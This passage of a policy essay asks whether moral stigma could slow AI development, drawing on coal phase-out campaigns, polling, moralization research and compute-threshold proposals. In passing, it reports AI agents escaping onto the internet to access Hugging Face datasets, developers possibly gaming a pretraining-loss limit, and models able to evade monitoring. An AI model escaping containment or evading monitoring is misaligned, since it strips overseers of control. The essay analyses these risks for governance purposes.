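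In *No New Coal*, Morro, Ratan and colleagues found no new Chinese investment in overseas coal plants after 2021. But Chinese investment in overseas energy of all kinds was also falling, so some of the drop in coal might have happened without the promise.

The promise also left room for argument about what counts as a new plant, so even a rule about construction has borderline cases. Chinese companies have kept supporting expansions of plants they had already backed, as well as "captive" plants, which supply a factory directly instead of the public grid. Outlook Business' *How China’s Continued Support for Overseas Coal Plants Contradicts 2021 Pledge* reports that they were still backing 7.7 GW in Indonesia. Indonesia's captive plants now total 20 GW, mostly for processing nickel and aluminium, and Global Energy Monitor sees signs that AI data centres could drive the next wave. The Philippines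 has also granted exemptions from its 2020 moratorium on new coal permits.

Banks and development lenders from other countries have pulled back too. Japan promised to stop publicly funding new coal abroad, and in 2022 it withdrew its funding for a planned expansion of the Matarbari plant in Bangladesh. *New data insights*, Alyssa Moore's update for Global Energy Monitor on coal finance outside China, reports that owners supplied nearly three-quarters of the money for deals closed in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of about 14% between 2010 and 2023. That share could easily fall again, because one Indian company, NTPC, closed about $7.7 billion of the newly identified financing. Some outside lending also continues, such as the $1.07 billion that a group of Indian banks lent for a coal plant in Botswana.

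### Was it stigma?

Cheap renewable energy is the most obvious rival explanation for the decline. A government that can get cheaper electricity from solar panels has no reason to propose a coal plant, whatever other governments think of coal. The timing also suggests the alliance did not start the decline. The number of countries planning or building coal plants had already fallen from 75 to 64 by 2016, a year before the alliance formed. But campaigns against particular projects began before the alliance did, so stigma could still have contributed to the early fall.

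The behaviour of lenders is harder to explain by cost alone. Some owners put their own money into new coal plants after outside lenders withdrew. The owners should have been just as reluctant if the plants were simply bad investments, so the lenders' withdrawal suggests that they cared about something besides expected profit. They may have been worried about their reputation, or more afraid than the owners that later climate policies would make the plants worthless.

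Air pollution is hard to separate from stigma because campaigners use it to create stigma. Pollution probably matters most where people can block a project. Hummer and colleagues describe strong local opposition to several large Indian expansions over pollution and displacement. One of these expansions, at Mahan, is part of a project that affected the livelihoods of an estimated 14,000 people. Construction began anyway, so having identifiable victims and a named company was not enough to stop it. In Vietnam, the developers of the Nam Dinh I plant switched their proposal from coal to imported gas. Gas would also violate a norm against all fossil fuels, so a change like this more likely reflects coal's own problems with cost, finance or dirty air.

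Concerns about energy security mostly weaken the norm. Chinese provinces approved many new coal plants after power shortages in 2021 and 2022, although later analyses blamed the shortages more on market rules and the grid than on a lack of power stations. *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that in the first month of the 2026 war with Iran, which drove up gas prices, at least eight countries announced plans to burn more coal or reconsider giving it up. But countries that import fuel can also protect themselves by building solar power, as Pakistan has done very quickly.

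The Chinese government cut back sharply on building coal plants abroad but let construction boom at home. National interest can explain the difference, because giving up an export business is much easier than risking blackouts at home. Discreteness can't, because a coal plant in Indonesia is just as visible and easy to date as one in Inner Mongolia.

Chinese and Indian officials justify new coal plants by citing needs such as reliable electricity. These sound more like ordinary reasons for wanting something useful than excuses for breaking a norm. India has openly set a target of about 100 GW of new coal capacity over seven years. China's latest five-year plan dropped an earlier promise to "strictly control" new coal projects. Both governments evidently expect little stigma, as do those that advertise their autonomous weapons.

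Expected restrictions can even speed up construction. Global Energy Monitor suggests that Chinese developers rushed out proposals in 2025 partly because they expected tighter limits later, a practice known in China as "storming the peak".

Cheap renewables probably did more than stigma to reduce the number of countries that want coal. Stigma helped by making lenders more cautious and by prompting a few governments, such as Morocco's, to set an end date for coal. It has not stopped the largest builders from wanting spare power stations.

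### Who would pay for the norm?

The norm has spread less among countries that sell fossil fuels. In 2023 nearly 200 countries agreed to transition away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, but they set no binding timetable. At the COP31 climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, Saudi Arabia and others refused to accept even references to that transition, according to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *COP31* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change then rejected a final pact because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels or climate finance. Because agreements required consensus, either side could block one. More than 20 countries announced national plans for the transition outside the negotiations, though Beyond Fossil Fuels complains that many of these only repackage existing policies.

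Colombia shows how quickly a producer can reverse course. Green and colleagues cited its then president, Gustavo Petro, as a sign that countries with a lot of coal and oil to sell could adopt the norm. Petro's government stopped awarding new exploration contracts, and in April 2026 it hosted 57 countries at a conference on moving away from fossil fuels. A new president took office in August and promised to revive exploration. AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports that Colombia has since left the coalition it helped to found. Its environment minister argued that the earlier restrictions had contributed to gas shortages, which forced some industries to burn dirtier fuels.

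Producers can also object that their sacrifice might achieve little. If one country stops drilling, the price may rise and other countries may drill more. Green and colleagues call this leakage and think governments could reduce it by making reciprocal commitments, but the negotiators in Turkey could not agree on such commitments.

Poorer countries have a different complaint, that these norms can be unfair to them. For *Fuelling injustice?*, Nazareth, Shawoo and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about four norms against fossil fuels, including phasing out coal power and ending public finance for fossil fuels abroad. They concluded that all four could help the transition, but that campaigners often frame them without considering who would bear the costs. A ban on new projects is especially open to this objection because it lets a country with hundreds of coal plants keep running them but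 stops a country with none from building its first, much as the nonproliferation treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

The objection that the norm costs too much is weaker now that solar panels are cheaper, but it still has some merit. In Zimbabwe, droughts have reduced the output of the country's main hydroelectric dam. The government has told metal smelters to find their own electricity, and some plan to build coal plants. Solar power might cost less over twenty years, but a smelter that runs all night would also need batteries or a better grid, and borrowing is expensive in poor countries. If lenders refuse to finance coal and don't offer cheap loans for the alternatives, the smelters will struggle to pay for the electricity they need.

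Green and colleagues accept this and suggest that an eventual treaty could provide money and technology for poorer countries. That would make the norm fairer, but rich governments would have to pay for it. Many developing countries left COP31 complaining about the lack of progress on climate finance. Morocco's promise to end coal power by 2040, probably the alliance's clearest success, depends on adequate international support.

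## Is AI becoming accepted or morally suspect as it spreads?

People had burned coal for centuries before anyone campaigned against it to protect the climate. AI chatbots became popular only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so opinions about them have had much less time to settle. One prediction is that daily use and steady small improvements will make advanced AI seem ordinary, as happened with cars. The opposite prediction is that people will come to see AI as wrong because it is spreading so fast and into so many parts of life.

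### More use without more approval

Americans are using AI more. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who use it every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that 49% of Americans now use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024.

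Americans' opinion of AI hasn't improved. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
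| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. Concern has since roughly levelled off, when it should have fallen if using AI made people comfortable with it, or kept rising if AI's spread alone provoked rejection. The moving-baseline model predicts a plateau like this when progress is steady, but the plateau could also mean that most people made up their minds in 2023 and haven't reconsidered.

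Other polls show more movement. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup, which ran the poll with Bentley University, says attitudes had improved for two years before 2026. The negative shift was largest among young adults, so people who grow up with the technology don't necessarily approve of it.

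The share of people who give a positive answer about AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys. In two surveys that offered a middle option, only 9% of people gave a positive answer, but in another survey 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

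Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

### Two milestones that passed quietly

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human in a typed conversation. He expected some people to object that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful". In March 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The result made some headlines but caused no great alarm. Pew's measure of concern was 51% the year before and 50% a few months later.

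In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The developers did not pause, and within two years several companies were selling such systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some of the loudest complaints came from users who missed an older model the company had withdrawn.

These episodes fit the prediction that AI will come to seem ordinary, but they are weak evidence for it. By 2025 many experts no longer thought the Turing test measured anything important, so the public may have been unimpressed rather than used to it. Most people had probably never heard of the limit in the open letter. By contrast, concern rose by 14 percentage points after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could try.

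### Does using AI make people accept it?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Each person rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The averages ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

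People with experience of a particular use of AI nearly always found it more acceptable than others did. More common uses also tended to be more accepted, with correlations of about 0.7. But people avoid doing things they think are wrong, so a single survey can't show whether use leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to use. The link was weaker for uses by organizations, but it was still present even though individuals often don't choose those uses, which is some evidence that exposure itself makes people more tolerant.

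Comparisons between countries show a different pattern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans think AI's present effect on society is negative, 10% think it is positive, and most consider it mixed. If moral rejection developed only in the West, it might restrain American companies much more than their Asian competitors.

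### When people oppose AI whatever its benefits

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies in which Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tried to distinguish opposition to AI because it makes mistakes from the belief that it is wrong in itself. People who object to the mistakes should relent if the mistakes stop, but people who think AI is wrong in itself would have no reason to.

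The researchers first analysed nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food, and it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. The researchers asked opponents whether they would change their minds if the technology turned out to be beneficial, whether a little of it was as bad as a lot, and whether it would be wrong everywhere, whatever local people thought. Most answered as people with a moral objection would. In an early version of the research, this was true of opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

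That comes close to a taboo. But most of 44% could mean little more than a fifth of the population, even for the least popular use. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, stresses that the moralizers are a minority. Some of them may also have been less rigid than they sounded. When asked to imagine that AI companions are beneficial, they may have disbelieved it and answered accordingly.

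The last study tested behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than another opinion poll because participants who avoided AI gave up a small benefit.

People who opposed one use of AI also tended to oppose the others, and a single general attitude explained people's answers better than separate attitudes to each use. This is consistent with the finding that some uses are far more acceptable than others. People who dislike AI art may also dislike AI in general, while nearly everyone prefers AI art to AI control of nuclear weapons.

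### Worry is not yet stigma

People can worry about AI and still use it, work for an AI company and vote for politicians who support one. Worry becomes stigma only if people lose standing for their involvement with AI.

Some people in the arts already treat AI use as morally suspect. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites a study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. Writers suspected of using AI have lost book deals and places on prize lists. Some of them may be innocent, because AI-text detectors are unreliable and more likely to wrongly flag the work of non-native speakers. False accusations could eventually make people doubt true ones, just as false alarms from a system for detecting weapons tests could make people doubt real detections.

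There is much less evidence that people shun those who build AI. Students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and activists vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. According to Semafor, only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. None of this shows that engineers at AI companies are losing friends or struggling to find jobs, as one would expect if people considered their work disgraceful.

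Voters haven't had much chance to punish national politicians over AI either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of adults disapprove of how Donald Trump handles AI. But in the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

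If only one party tries to stigmatize AI, the issue could become as partisan as gain-of-function research. In a poll that began in late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a 5-point gap (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point gap. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the increase. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

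Opposition has had the most effect on data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among other places. A data centre, like a coal plant, is an identifiable target, and its neighbours can object to it without having a theory about the future of AI.

### Do complaints about AI art help the case against superintelligence?

Most of this opposition is unrelated to superintelligence. People object to AI art because it competes with artists, and to data centres because they use water and electricity. Few surveys cover more advanced AI. In one that did, a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 cited by Roser, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. These percentages are high, but people can tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned about extinction without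 having to act on it. The poll question also didn't measure whether people thought trying to build such a system would be wrong.

Luccioni and LaCroix think the two kinds of objection hinder each other. They argue that "AI" has no single clear meaning, and note that posters at one kind of protest can show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about water. In their view, fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms such as pollution and lost work, and helps AI companies because a product that might destroy civilization sounds powerful and therefore valuable.

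Companies can probably profit from such fears, but a company could exaggerate a danger for publicity and still be building something dangerous. The profit motive also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell, including many who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, are worried.

Campaigners against superintelligence have the opposite reason to worry about dilution. Companies can meet many everyday objections without slowing AI development. They can pay artists, recycle water and build their own power stations, and then claim to have listened to the public. A campaign that relied on those complaints would lose much of its support while the most advanced research continued.

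Still, campaigns often gain from supporters with other motives, as the abolitionists did from people mainly concerned about sailors. People who stop a data centre because of its noise also stop whatever its owner would have trained there, unless the owner builds it elsewhere. And if many people have one general attitude to AI, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, someone who already dislikes AI art may be easier to persuade about superintelligence. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

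Human control may be the most promising common ground. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This concern covers both a chatbot that decides who gets a loan and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, but it doesn't yet identify anything a developer must not do.

### Could a backlash slow AI down?

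The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that AI could become morally suspect. Forecasts of advanced AI usually assume that money and talent will keep flowing into the field, and Miller thinks moral stigma could cut off both. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence to provoke anger, and thought decades of science fiction had prepared people for it.

Miller's argument depends on how sensitive AI researchers are to shame. They are used to being admired and well paid, and most could find good work elsewhere. If their friends and families came to see AI research as evil, many might leave and few students would replace them. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI companies too. A few million committed and influential supporters could be enough for the movement, because they would far outnumber the people who work in the industry.

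Miller's precedents include intelligence research and behaviour genetics, which he says have lost funding and students because of stigma. The comparison is limited because scientists in those fields depend heavily on universities and public grants, while AI companies can pay for their own research.

Readers of Miller's argument replied that AI is too useful for shame to stop it. Pornography and gambling are huge industries despite being disreputable. At least one government would probably treat advanced AI as essential to national security, whatever its citizens thought. Another reader expected plenty of outrage over misuse of today's systems, but doubted that it would extend to the research that could lead to something worse.

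Miller answers the comparison with pornography by saying that a few people with a camera can make pornography cheaply, while an advanced AI model needs a great deal of money, skilled staff and computing power. This is a good reply, because campaigners can apply pressure to each of those. But a reader pointed out that if stigma drove away the people who minded it, those willing to work despite it would decide what got built.

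Events since 2023 support both sides. Much of the public hostility that Miller predicted has appeared, and in some places it has stopped construction. But AI still attracts money and talent, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Miller's prediction covers the years up to 2043, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

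AI's benefits remain a strong argument for its supporters. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that surveyed voters agreed more with calls for careful stewardship of AI, and even with condemnation of it, than with sweeping praise. Yet 38% agreed with a statement by OpenAI head Sam Altman praising AI for speeding up scientific progress, and only 18% disagreed. The argument for competing with China persuades fewer people. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it highly important that the government's approach to AI focus on this competition.

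### Would an accident change people's minds?

A serious AI accident would have a date and perhaps victims, unlike AI's gradual improvement. The airship *Hindenburg* burned in front of newsreel cameras in May 1937, killing 36 people, and passengers never went back to airships. But aeroplanes were already becoming a better way to travel, so the disaster discredited a technology people could easily give up.

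Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because countries responded to the same accident in different ways. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, while France kept most of its electricity nuclear. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement decades before the accident, and an earlier government had once agreed to a phase-out. Fukushima seems to have strengthened an existing campaign.

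An accident may also discredit a company instead of a technology. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors abandoned the business about a year later, but its competitor Waymo kept expanding. If one AI developer lost control of a model, its rivals could similarly blame that developer's carelessness and keep building their own.

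A small test came in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and accessed datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident had a date and a known company behind it, but no victims the public could picture. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" AI made OpenAI's security failures look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. Companies may escape stigma if people blame the technology instead.

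The incident doesn't seem to have changed opinion much about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, five months before the incident, and AP-NORC put it at 64% two months after. Pew also let people answer "not sure", so comparing the two polls could miss a modest change in either direction.

Even strong outrage might not last. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025) summarizes research by Daniel Effron and William Brady on what happens when news of wrongdoing goes viral. Hearing the same story repeatedly dulls people's emotional response, which can make them condemn the act less, although Effron and Brady also propose a competing process when the news comes from several sources. A series of minor AI accidents could therefore have the opposite effect from one terrible accident, by getting people used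 to them.

An accident would stigmatize bids for superintelligence only if people blamed the attempt to build more capable systems. A crash caused by a badly designed driverless car or a terrorist's use of a chatbot wouldn't lead them to do so, since the obvious remedies are better cars and stricter controls on users. A system that escaped its developers and hurt people would give them much more reason to. But rival companies could cite the escape as a reason to build a safer system first, and a government that feared its competitors might agree.

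## Which act in a bid for superintelligence could be condemned?

To blame a company for trying to build superintelligence, people have to say what it did that an ordinary AI company doesn't, since both buy chips, train models and hire engineers. Campaigners therefore need to single out an identifiable step, as abolitionists did with the slave voyage and supporters of "No New Fossil" did with the permit. Several groups have proposed rules, but the rules apply to quite different acts.

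### What the main proposals would forbid

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would forbid developing superintelligence until its conditions on safety and public support are met, but what this would cover is less clear. In the press release, Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the statement's introduction, which refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that outperformed everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would meet only the first definition. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

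The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but doesn't choose any. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggests possibilities such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people. A company could obey all of these bans and still build superintelligence. The IPU, a worldwide association of national parliaments, lists the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems among the main concerns. That is more relevant to superintelligence, but it doesn't yet identify an act to condemn.

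The most specific text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty also forbids things that inspectors can measure, such as training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations or keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored facility. Anyone who exceeds the training limit without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove intent, much as the general purpose criterion lets chemical weapons inspectors question a company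 whose stocks are too large for its stated purpose.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose risks to society as a whole. It requires the developer to notify officials, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company can cross this threshold openly and remain respectable, because it breaks the law only if it neglects those duties.

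Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI project "destabilizing" if it threatens the survival of other states, above all when one state bids for dominance over the rest. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They want to deter bids for dominance, but such a bid has no particular size or date, and they list defining the thresholds for escalation among the hard problems still to solve. A rival that mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance could start a war, so vagueness is more dangerous here than in a campaign to shame someone.

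### A training run above a limit

A compute threshold is defined by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ and about two centuries to perform 10²⁶.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before starting a training run whether the run will cross it. The MIRI researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

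A limit on training computation must specify which stages of training count. After pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. If the limit covered only pretraining, a company could stay under it and do the rest of the training afterwards. The draft treaty therefore counts both stages, and sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

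Outsiders can't tell from satellite images how many operations a computing run uses. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. These inspectors could easily identify who was responsible for a violation, but so far they are only a proposal.

The limit would also affect many companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, but by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of those had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and their makers would need an exemption to train successors on the same scale. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

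### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

operations needed = C ÷ rᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. The draft treaty relies on an older estimate of threefold a year.

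| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, a developer three years from now could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and still stay below the treaty's strict limit. In five years, the half-million dollars' worth of chips that would now need two centuries to train such a model could train an equally capable one in under ten days.

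These rates are averages over past years and may not last. Researchers find many improvements by running experiments on many chips, so a treaty that restricted computing power might also slow the gains in efficiency. But progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate in the draft treaty, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods too, although its drafters say they dislike doing so.

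Recent disclosures by Anthropic make the problem more immediate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set performance records. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

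The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because small unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than expected. Another user replied that "most" leaves open whether the company's largest models used more. A limit of 10²⁶ might therefore still catch some of the most capable systems but would miss others near the frontier.

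Efficiency may not be the whole explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have to divide their chips between pretraining, later training and serving customers, which had recently made larger pretraining runs less attractive. If that is why companies chose smaller runs, they could return to bigger ones when chips become more plentiful.

### Would a better measurement help?

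In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Unlike a limit on computing operations, a limit on loss would account for more efficient pretraining. Each company would promise not to cross the limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

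In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of a limit on loss but points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The two models were tested under somewhat different conditions, but Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same problem. Their scores rose from 130 to 140 even though their losses were almost identical.

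凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports Kaplan's concern that a developer could cheat by making its loss look worse, which it could do easily without weakening the model. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Anthropic would track several things together, including a finished model's overall capability and its ability to evade monitoring. This would describe the danger better, but the public would find a rule with several measurements harder to apply.

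### Can an arbitrary number hold?

A compute threshold could be arbitrary, like a speed limit or Schelling's parallels of latitude, and wouldn't have to mark the exact point where AI becomes dangerous. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works fairly well because drivers, police and courts all use the same number, even though nothing special happens to a car between 50 and 51.

They could also lower the limit. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Agreeing on a schedule of cuts in advance would avoid a new negotiation every year, but the cuts would have to be steep. At sixfold annual progress, a tenfold cut, such as from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

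One objection is that a limit encourages work just below it. After the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions that Chinese companies could legally buy, so American officials tightened the rules a year later. A company with a limit of 10²⁵ operations would likewise have a strong incentive to use 9.9 × 10²⁴ as cleverly as possible. That may still be much safer than having no limit, but nobody would be ashamed of working just below it.

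The draft treaty cites a 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argues that numbers prevent disputes about the meaning of words. But the two sides argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because it was hard to estimate an explosion's size from ground tremors. Both governments also kept testing below 150 kilotons until the 1990s, so the agreement restrained the largest explosions without stigmatizing smaller ones.

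Drunk driving suggests that people could stigmatize breaking a limit on training runs even if the limit fell every year, and the same run went from respectable to shameful. Many governments have lowered the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and drunk driving hasn't become more respectable as a result. The stigma attaches to driving drunk, and the legal limit only determines who counts as drunk.

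People know what a drunk driver is, and scientists can measure how alcohol affects reaction times, but superintelligence has no agreed test. A compute threshold would stand for a danger that nobody has measured, so sceptics could dismiss each reduction in the threshold as another guess. Campaigners would have to persuade people that some kinds of AI development are wrong before the threshold could help to identify them.

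### Building a large data centre

A data centre is much easier to see than a training run. A rule against building data centres above a certain size would be clear, and outsiders could check it with satellites and electricity records.

A ban on large data centres would be too broad, because it would affect many companies that don't train leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half.

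Companies could also connect several smaller sites. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they work on a task together or have a fast enough connection. A single cabinet of Nvidia's newer chips can exceed the treaty's size limit, but the treaty requires clusters above that limit to be monitored, not closed. The forbidden act would be running the chips where inspectors can't check them. Banning that would burden ordinary users much less than a ban on construction, but it would require far more trust in the inspectors.

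### Letting AI do the research

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning that AI repeatedly builds better AI with nobody properly in charge. This candidate is probably the closest to what people fear about superintelligence.

Handing research over to an AI model is among the hardest acts to identify, because there is no obvious day on which it happens. An engineer may ask a model to fix a line of code, then to write a whole program, then to choose the next experiment.

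Outsiders can't see much of this either. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. More access alone wouldn't settle what the evidence means. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

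Better measurements might help identify an act that could be condemned. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half of the company's computing power goes to serving customers. Ordinary users might benefit from such a rule. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would still have to decide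 which research makes models more capable, and a project to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

### Saying that superintelligence is the goal

Announcing a plan to build superintelligence is a discrete act with a named speaker, and condemning it would place almost no burden on ordinary users. But companies could respond by keeping quiet about the goal while pursuing it.

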